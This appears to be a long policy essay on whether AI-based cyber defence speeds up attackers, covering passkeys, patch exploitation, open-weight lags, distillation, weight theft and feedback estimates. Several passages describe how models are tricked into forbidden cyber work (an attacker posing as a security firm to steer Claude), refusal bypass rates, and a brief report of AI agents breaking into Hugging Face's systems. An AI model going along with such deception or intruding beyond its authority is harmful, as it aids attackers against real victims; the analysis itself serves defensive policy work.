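The strongest protections against a persuasive attacker don't depend on whether the victim is persuaded. A *passkey* replaces a password with a secret key that stays on the user's phone or computer. When the user logs in, the device signs a message with the key, but only for the website the key was created for. If a convincing email sends a nurse to a copy of the hospital's login page, her phone has no key for that address, and she has no password to type in. Older kinds of multi-factor login send the user a code, which helps against stolen passwords, but a caller can still persuade the user to read the code aloud.

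Most break-ins exploit familiar weaknesses. In the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through flaws in internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote-access services, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Passkeys address much of the phishing and account misuse, and taking unnecessary systems off the internet removes some of the exposed applications and remote-access services.

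*Memory-safe* code prevents a family of flaws that attackers have exploited for decades, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. C allows such errors, while languages such as Rust and Java check for them. Microsoft's engineers have estimated that about 70 per cent of the serious flaws they fix each year are of this kind. Memory-safe programs can still have other flaws, and 12 of the 18 real flaws that DARPA first counted in the Cyber Challenge were in Java programs. Rewriting old code is slow and expensive, and companies may use a frontier model to help, but the new code needs no model to provide its protection once it is running.

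Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent biological attacks by comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. This is ordinary database work, but the screening can become outdated. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that some screening software missed, and that software updates caught most of them. Screening for resemblance to known dangers may therefore need modest AI, while checking the customer does not.

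An air filter is harder to outwit, because it removes particles whatever they contain. In a room where someone is breathing out a virus at a steady rate, the concentration settles at

concentration = rate of release / (room volume × air changes per hour)

In a classroom with two air changes an hour, adding filters equivalent to four more reduces the concentration of airborne virus to a third, whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. Filters give less protection to people talking face to face, because they breathe each other's air before it reaches the filter.

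A defence that needs no AI can still fail when attackers' abilities improve. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody has known how to solve quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that in December 2026 the US government and eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. Mowshowitz was still waiting for the details to become clear. Post-quantum cryptography needs no AI either, but organisations may have to install it sooner than they had planned.

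### Who should get what first

Developers of frontier models argue that defenders should get the strongest ones before attackers do. Anthropic made this case in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), and DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, similarly described the Cyber Challenge systems as an edge for defenders against adversaries who use AI. The reasoning follows from the example of the program with 100 flaws, where whoever runs the new model first finds the extra 30 first, and a flaw that the maker has fixed stays fixed.

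The same model can also find those flaws for an attacker. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one attempt in twelve still succeeds. Developers can reply that holding the model back would delay attackers only briefly, because others will soon build something similar. Haigh expects open models with Astra's cyber skills during 2027. That reply is convincing about who should get an existing model first, and software makers should probably have it before the public. But it doesn't show that anyone should build the next model sooner, and only building it sooner would add to the driver.

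Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants society to choose which technologies to speed up. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) calls this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, and argues for putting money and talent into technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack. His examples include air filtration, secure hardware and mathematical proofs that software does what it should. He also values such protections because they can spread widely without central control, and he distrusts concentrated power.

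Critics can point out that many technologies can be used for both defence and attack. A tool that finds software flaws protects a company that runs it on its own code, but it also helps a criminal who runs it on someone else's. Buterin's approach works best where the difference is physical, as with an air filter, which can't be turned into a weapon. For AI itself, he relies on more than sorting defensive technologies from offensive ones. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he accepted that defences might not arrive in time if AI advanced very fast. He proposed legal liability and, if that proved insufficient, a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI. His strategy is therefore less opposed to restricting frontier models than its name suggests.

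In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model, because the model lacks the necessary context. A model asked for a friendly email about an unpaid bill cannot distinguish an accountant from a thief, but an email filter, a browser or a bank has more information. Their approach, which they call resilience, includes using AI for defence, and they expect automatic flaw-finding to favour defenders, as fuzzing did.

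The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy fits this view. It recommends passkeys, tested backups, less exposure to the internet, and fixing flaws within hours instead of days. Haigh acknowledged that none of it was new. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the tools and standards to protect the country "already exist".

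This also weakens the argument, because if organisations have had this advice for years and still use default passwords, a strategy that depends on their following it may protect few of them in time. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames "years of technical debt" and missing basic protections for the gaps that AI has exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that slow organisations would also be slow to benefit from better AI. A hospital that takes three months to install an update gains little from a model that finds the flaw a week earlier. Spending on faster updates would protect it against flaws found by people as well as by AI.

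## How capabilities built for defence reach attackers

A defence that needs a frontier model can strengthen attackers through at least nine routes, some of which take hours and others years. Defenders open or widen some of these routes, for example when a software maker publishes a patch that shows where the flaw was. Other routes would exist even if nobody used AI for defence, because companies build capable models to sell for many purposes.

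Routes that would exist without a defence still count towards its footprint, because they carry to attackers whatever capabilities the defenders' demand adds. If a security company's money makes a new model arrive a month sooner, open-weight imitations will probably arrive about a month sooner too. Defensive work contributes most to the first four routes in the table.

| Route | What defensive work adds | Time it takes | Main obstacle |
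|---|---|---|---|
| One skill serves both sides | Training aimed at security | None, once an attacker has the model | Limits on access |
| Repairs reveal flaws | More repairs | Hours to days | Fast installation of updates |
| Published methods and tools | The methods and tools | Days to months | Skill and computing needed to run them |
| Sales pay for the next model | Extra revenue | A year or so | Security's small share of sales |
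| Falling cost | Nothing directly | Months to years | Money, chips and expertise |
| Open-weight models | Nothing directly | About 3 to 10 months | Developers who keep their models closed |
| Distillation | Special accounts that imitators can abuse | Months | Detection of fraudulent accounts |
| Misuse of a product | Permissions that attackers can claim | Same day | Refusals and account bans |
| Stolen models | More copies in more places | Hours, once a thief is inside | The developer's security |

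### One skill for both sides

A tool that finds software flaws has to show that they are real, or its users waste time on false alarms. The usual proof is an input that makes the program fail, as in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. An attacker needs the same input and then has to turn the failure into control of the machine. A model that is good at finding and proving flaws has therefore learned the first part of an attack.

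The defensive gains are large. Anthropic and Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Mozilla's Firefox browser and found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Anthropic then gave a stronger model, Mythos Preview, to a group that grew to about 200 vetted organisations through Project Glasswing. By late May 2026 the group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

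The same model can also write attacks. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Mythos Preview built a complete attack in 56 of 410 attempts on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web-page code.

Glasswing's own contribution is harder to measure. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a study that compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic had excluded. Compared with the Chinese companies, the Glasswing firms each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month, on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40 per cent, or roughly 12 a month. Anthropic had picked the Glasswing firms, and the study could count only the flaws that firms made public.

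AI models would probably have most of this skill even if no one developed them for defence. Help Net Security describes both models that solved AISI's Zero Energy network as general-purpose, so their skill at attack came with abilities that OpenAI sells for other work. But in November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research. Any abilities it has beyond those of the general-purpose models come from defensive work.

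An attacker who gets an AI model built for defence can use its capabilities immediately. Protection depends on the *defender head start*, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting it.

### Repairs that reveal the flaw

When a software maker repairs a flaw, anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see which lines changed, and so roughly where the flaw was. In an open-source program, the change is often public before the update reaches users, and users who delay the update remain exposed for longer.

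Turning a software patch into an attack used to require scarce experts, but Anthropic reports that frontier models have largely removed this bottleneck. Its Mythos Preview model built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. It also built them from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, even though the source code is not public.

Attackers may not need a restricted model. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They gave it a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since that version came out. The model built attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and a user only had to open a web page for them to work. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build, according to a Russian news article, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3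 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

The same article gives two reasons for caution. First, the public fixes alone were not enough to produce an attack. Each attack also depended on an unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time and Mozilla has since fixed. Second, a similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000.

Even a hint about a flaw may sometimes be enough for AI to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a programmer's report that his AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, before the public repair existed. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a repair, to protect people who update slowly. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, it explains that it made an exception for some flaws the model had found,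 because so many other projects needed to learn from them.

Software makers published repairs long before AI, so AI-based defence widens an existing route to attackers. Suppose a company publishes 10 repairs a month and a hospital installs them three months late, so it is always missing 30. If an AI tool triples the number of flaws the company finds and fixes, the hospital will be missing 90. In Anthropic's two tests, about four repairs in ten led to a working attack. At that rate, attackers would have about 36 usable flaws instead of 12. If the hospital cut its delay to three days, it would be missing about 3 repairs, and perhaps one would give attackers a usable flaw.

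The flaws existed before the repairs, and an attacker with a good model might have found some of them anyway. Releasing more repairs helps people who install them quickly but can hurt those who don't.

That trade-off may already be visible in the critical flaws that software makers disclosed in October 2026, which were so numerous that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing software. The number of disclosures rises whether defenders or attackers are finding more flaws, so it cannot separate the two effects.

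### Published methods and tools

Defenders also publish papers, code and tools, which an attacker can download in minutes. Mozilla attributes its sudden success at finding flaws to more capable models and to better techniques for steering them, running many at once and filtering out mistaken reports. Booz Allen similarly argues that risk should be judged by the full system, including the software around the model. A published technique can therefore make an attacker's existing model more effective.

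Getting a published tool to work can take much longer than downloading it. All seven systems from the AI Cyber Challenge were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, though other researchers later adapted one. An attacker with a capable AI coding model could probably do that kind of work faster today.

Some companies publish defensive models as well as code. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Cisco's Antares models, which anyone can download to search code for flaws. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

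Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, he says, but a hospital can't. Both arguments can be right about different tools. An attacker who uses a model to find a suspicious line of code must still do the difficult work of exploiting it, unless the model can also write a working attack.

### Sales that pay for the next model

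When a company buys AI-based defence, some of the money can pay for training a more capable model. The blogger jyn says that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, both became paid products after their initial funding. OpenAI's announcement describes the users of GPT-6 Cyber as "select Daybreak Red customers".

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, which means spending grew about 2.8-fold a year. If a developer's budget grows at this rate and security customers supply 5 per cent of it, losing them would set the developer back by about 18 days. If they supply 20 per cent, the delay would be 2.6 months.

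Both figures assume that nobody else would replace the money. Investors often would, since they fund developers in the hope of much larger sales later. The money also takes a while to have an effect, because a developer has to buy computing and then train and test the model.

### Cheaper training

The other routes would exist if nobody used AI for defence. Pilz and colleagues explain why capabilities would spread even if developers never published a model and nobody stole one. They adapted their argument from a 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues about the efficient use of training data. In their model, performance depends on the money invested in computing:

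performance = f(investment)

AI development becomes more efficient every year, because chips become cheaper and algorithms need fewer calculations. As a result, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the *access effect*). The same money also buys better performance, so the biggest investors move ahead (the *performance effect*).

Training a program to recognise objects in photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over that period, the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the calculations needed about every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 each year, or 160 over four years, which roughly accounts for the actual fall by a factor of about 200.

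Suppose a new attack capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and training costs fall by the same factor of 3.6 a year. A team with $10 million can train an equal model after 1.8 years, and a team with $1 million after 3.6 years. But by the time the $10 million team catches up, $100 million buys ten times as much effective computing, so the original developer has a better model again.

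Pilz and colleagues conclude that leaders in AI could use their newer models to defend everyone against older ones that have spread. They caution that the lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. They also note that in some fields defence may be harder than attack even with a better model. They suspect biology is one of these fields, because a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

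Since 2023 the leading AI companies have stayed ahead and defenders have used their models, much as Pilz and colleagues expected. But capabilities have spread within months, much faster than in the paper's example, which assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop that assumption later in the paper and discuss access through online services, published models and theft. The companies now following the leaders also spend far more than a small research team, and several publish their models.

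### Open-weight models

An *open-weight model* has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Once its developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them or monitor how people use them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Attackers therefore get a closed model's capability without its restrictions once an open-weight model matches it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index to compare the best open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only skill at cyberattacks, as does *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by Lee and Barry (2026), who work at Epoch AI.

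| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

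The estimates show no clear trend. The lag in general ability seems to have grown slightly, while AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had shrunk. Epoch AI's estimate of four months may also be low, because Epoch AI compares the gap in scores to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag also varies with the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

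AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models, which it had not tuned for the tests.

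In July AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the sudden jump made by Mythos Preview in April. On one test, an open model did so within months. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, built a complete attack on Chrome's engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 56, and the difference could easily be chance. But Anthropic ran these tests and used them to warn about open models, and Lee and Barry's broader index puts GLM-5.3 further behind.

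Open models are catching up unevenly. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a second one, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It set a record for open-weight models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in attacking software, according to The Decoder. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2.

The main obstacle on this route is a developer's decision not to publish a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That head start was much shorter than the months closed developers can give their partners, although theirs also depends on nobody else publishing an equal model.

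### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model to imitate a stronger one by sending the stronger model many questions and training on its answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Competitors can do it too, often against the stronger model's terms of use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

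Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the accusation. Fortune (2026) questioned where abuse ends and standard industry practice begins. A later claim about Z.ai has less support. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

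It is also unclear how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, they would total about 32 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained its V3 model on nearly 15 trillion. Distillation on this scale cannot supply a model's general knowledge. It may matter much more in the last stage of training, which uses far less data and teaches a model to reason and use tools. Anthropic reports that the campaigns focused on reasoning, tool use and programming.

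Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may be a poor way to copy attacking skills. This is plausibly because American companies train their public models to refuse most requests to build attacks, which leaves the copy few examples to learn from. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at attacking tasks.

Defensive work can weaken that barrier. Security researchers need models that refuse less, so developers offer them special access. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for its security research, education and start-up programmes, because people most often used these three to set up fraudulent accounts. It also looks for repetitive questions arriving through many accounts at once. But networks that resell access replace banned accounts, and one ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

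### Falling prices for the same skill

An attacker with access to a capable model still has to pay to run it, but the price is falling. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. The research group MIT FutureTech estimated a factor of 5 to 10. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI compared prices per token, while MIT FutureTech priced whole test runs. Newer models often write much more text before they answer, so the price per token can fall faster than the cost of a task. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

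The most advanced model that solved Zero Energy did so for a typical cost of $168. The table shows what the same attack would cost later at each rate.

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $34 | $6.70 |
| 10 times | $17 | $1.70 |
| 50 times | $3.40 | $0.07 |

Both estimates cover general tests, so they may not hold for attacks. AISI's comparisons suggest that prices for cyber tasks are also falling quickly. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. At that rate, the price would fall to about a fifteenth in a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 where Claude Opus 4.5 had cost $12.50, a 45-fold difference after five months. Some of this gap reflects what each company chooses to charge.

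The testing company Vals found a similar difference on simulated company networks, according to Mediafax. A DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the objectives at $2 to $3 an attempt, while a restricted OpenAI model completed 81 per cent at $17 to $46. The OpenAI model's lead was wider on the harder of the two networks, where it completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model completed 21.

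Rayan Krishnan, the chief executive of Vals, points out that low prices also help defenders, because a small company can afford to test its own network. Attackers gain more from cheap attempts in one respect, since they can try thousands of targets and need to break into only a few. However, lower prices help them only with models they can use, and they still need chips or an account with someone who has them.

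### Misuse of a released product

An attacker can also subscribe to the developer's service and describe a harmful task as a harmless one. If the model doesn't detect the deception, the attacker gets help the same day.

The developer relies on Astra to refuse harmful requests, but about one in twelve attempts to trick it still succeeds. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of success after eight tries. Closing the account after three suspicious attempts would reduce that chance to about 23 per cent. Refusals therefore work much better when the developer also notices repeated attempts, which it cannot do once a model is running on somebody else's computer.

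The best-known case comes from Anthropic's autumn 2025 report, cited by Booz Allen, on the first large espionage campaign that AI carried out almost entirely by itself. By Anthropic's account, the attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Developers have to permit some defensive testing, because a model that refused all of it would be useless to real security firms, and attackers can pretend to work for one.

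### Stolen models

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets all the capabilities the developer built into it and can remove the safeguards. The thief needs access to the developer's systems, through a break-in or an insider, and enough computing power to run the model. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

A model can be copied quickly unless something limits the transfer speed. GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's model, has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each. A connection of one gigabit per second would copy that in about 43 minutes. If the developer limited the traffic leaving its servers to one megabit per second, the copy would take a month, giving somebody more time to notice. Larger models take proportionally longer.

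Two early leaks of AI models happened after developers gave copies to other people. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of one of its models. Each copy given to a defender is another that somebody could steal, but some defenders want a model on their own servers. A hospital may not want to send patient data to a developer, and a power company may need its defences to work when the internet is down.

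## How strong the AI feedback could be

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that building AI to counter AI-enabled threats may also speed up attackers' capabilities. To estimate by how much, treat today's AI-assisted attacks as one unit of hazard, and ask how much of that unit would be missing if nobody had bought more AI because of the attacks. The missing share is the loop gain, g. (In the formula H = H0 / (1 − g), the extra hazard is g × H.)

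### The three links in days

The response is the share of frontier developers' budgets that exists only because AI-assisted attacks grew. The footprint is how much sooner that money makes the next model arrive. If budgets grow 2.8-fold a year, as the estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 suggest, each 1 per cent of the budget is worth about 3.6 days. The sensitivity is how much larger the hazard becomes when attackers get each capability a day sooner, which is 0.38 per cent if the hazard grows fourfold a year. For a response of 1 per cent,

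g = 1 per cent × 3.6 days per per cent × 0.0038 per day ≈ 0.014

The table repeats this for other shares and growth rates, with compounding.

| Share of budgets due to attacks | Models arrive sooner by | g if the hazard doubles yearly | g if it grows fourfold | g if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 18 days | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 79 days | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
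| 50% | 246 days | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

There is some evidence on the sensitivity. AISI's measure of attacking skill doubled every 4.7 months, or grew about sixfold a year, and AISI wrote in December 2026 that it had no evidence the acceleration would slow, The Straits Times reported. But damage need not grow as fast as skill. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says attackers "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). If half the hazard comes from mid-tier models that attackers would have anyway, bringing the frontier forward affects only the other half, and the gains in the table roughly halve.

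The footprint estimate is probably too high, because investors would replace some of the lost sales and progress also depends on researchers and ideas. The response is the least certain step in the feedback.

### Who pays for frontier models

Air conditioning is growing mostly because people are getting richer, and Zhang and colleagues attribute only 8.3 per cent of the warming this growth causes to a hotter climate. In AI, the counterpart of rising income is demand for help with programming, writing and office work.

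The way Claude Mythos Preview became skilled at finding software flaws suggests that this ordinary demand dominates. Anthropic did not train the model for that task, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), the study of Project Glasswing that Mediafax summarised. The skill emerged because the model got better at reasoning about code and working alone, and software companies would have paid for both improvements.

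Government contracts are small next to the developers' other income. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full amount would be about 1.5 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, and the contract covers much more than defence against AI-assisted attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month for security work. At $10 per million tokens, a high estimate since most of the text is probably input, that would be $36 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

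Anthropic initially subsidised Glasswing, committing up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Free access can create paying customers later, and both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak became paid products. Neither company appears to publish what share of its sales comes from security.

Without that figure, any estimate of the gain is partly guesswork. Suppose all security customers together supply 5 per cent of frontier budgets, and half of that money would be spent even if no attacker used AI, because banks and software makers had flaws to find long before attackers did so. The response is then 2.5 per cent, models arrive about 9 days sooner, and g is about 0.03 if the hazard grows fourfold a year. That is roughly eight times the gain for air conditioning, but it raises the hazard by only about 3 per cent. Responses between 1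 and 5 per cent would put g between about 0.01 and 0.07.

However, defence is hard to distinguish from ordinary business. The firms with early access to Mythos Preview include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also build frontier models or invest in the companies that do. When Google spends more on AI, it may do so partly to protect its browser, but that part of the spending can't be separated from the rest.

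### Defence as a reason to go faster

Sales may understate the response if fear of attacks also persuades governments and investors to support faster AI development. But in 2026, public calls for faster use of AI in defence are more common than public calls for faster development.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* is an open letter in favour of a "global surge in cyber defense". More than 100 organisations signed it, many of which would profit from the surge. The signatories include AI developers such as Anthropic and Google, security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and customers such as Citi and General Motors.

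OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders an advantage before attackers widely have the same abilities. OpenAI asks governments to encourage investment in security and to put advanced AI into defenders' hands. But the paper lists "pacing the frontier" among its aims, so it does not use defence as a reason to build the next model sooner.

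OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, which describes an automated operation that continually finds and repairs flaws, comes closer to stating the case for going faster. It includes an illustrative chart, not based on measurements, in which the abilities of frontier models and of widely available models both rise ever faster. Defenders' abilities stay flat at first, then climb until they meet the frontier curve and follow it. If defenders have to stay on that curve to be safe, they will need every new model, which is the condition for a strong feedback loop. The chart leaves out any effect of their demand on the frontier.

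Booz Allen asks for faster AI in offence as well as defence. It wants the United States to reach "cyber overmatch", a lead so large that rivals cannot contest it. It cites reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in another Asian country in August 2026.

### Competition between firms and states

Two countries cannot both have overmatch, and each may treat the other's defence as a threat. Suppose country A's developers move ahead by one day because of demand for defence, and country B responds with 0.6 of a day of extra progress. A responds to that with 0.36 of a day, and so on. A's total is

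1 + 0.36 + 0.13 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56 days

The 9 days in the earlier estimate then become 14, and g rises from about 0.03 to 0.05. If each country matched 90 per cent of the other's progress, A's total would be 5.3 days for each original day, and g would be about 0.17. Nobody has measured how strongly either country responds. Much of the competition would exist without any cyberattacks, because both governments also want AI for economic growth and ordinary weapons.

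Firms also compete to supply defenders. In March 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models. Weeks later OpenAI said it would extend its programme for vetted defenders to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. A developer that holds back can therefore lose the customer without slowing the technology. This competition affects which firm gets the money more than the total spent, so it adds less to the gain than rivalry between states could.

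### Safety work that improves the product

Some work on AI safety may also strengthen the driver by making models more useful. The usual example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly as a step towards AI systems that do what people intend. It later helped turn language models into helpful assistants, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 drew a lot of money into AI.

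Critics and defenders of RLHF disagree about how much it contributed to that success. The critics argue that the technology needed it to sell. The defenders reply that training on well-written example dialogues would have worked nearly as well, that ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could open a web page and talk to it, and that somebody would soon have used RLHF anyway. If the defenders are right, the safety research only brought the product forward by a short time.

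Safety research can also add to the driver if developers can get better safety results just by building larger models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores on common safety benchmarks rise with general ability. They gave 26 chat models ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and derived one capability score per model, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation in results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

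| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
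| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary tests correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. By that standard, the tests in the top four rows measure much the same thing as a test of general ability. The researchers call it *safetywashing* when a developer presents a more capable model as progress on safety.

These figures show that more capable models score better on some safety tests, not that safety research speeds up AI. This creates a bad incentive, because a developer can meet a target on TruthfulQA by training a bigger model. Meeting a target on sycophancy would take other work, since making models bigger did not reduce it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently on particular tests.

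### When more effort on both sides favours defence

A rise in everyone's capabilities does not have to favour attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws in the same software. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. If attackers spend effort A and defenders spend D, neither more than N, the attackers end up with

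A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defenders have missed. A is the number they find, and the fraction is the chance that the defenders have not found the same one. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At low effort the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so more searching by both helps the attackers. Once effort passes 50, defenders find so many flaws that few remain for attackers. If better AI doubles both sides' effort from 25 to 50, attackers gain, but if it doubles their effort from 45 to 90, attackers lose more than half of the flaws they could have exploited. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders do better still if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely when both use similar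 AI models.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but software companies add them all the time. Suppose a company introduces 10 flaws a month and repairs a tenth of its existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 100, where repairs match additions. If a better AI model raises the repair rate to three-tenths a month, the number falls to about 33. If the company also uses AI to write three times as much code with the same error rate, the number returns to 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the long run clearly favours defence only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

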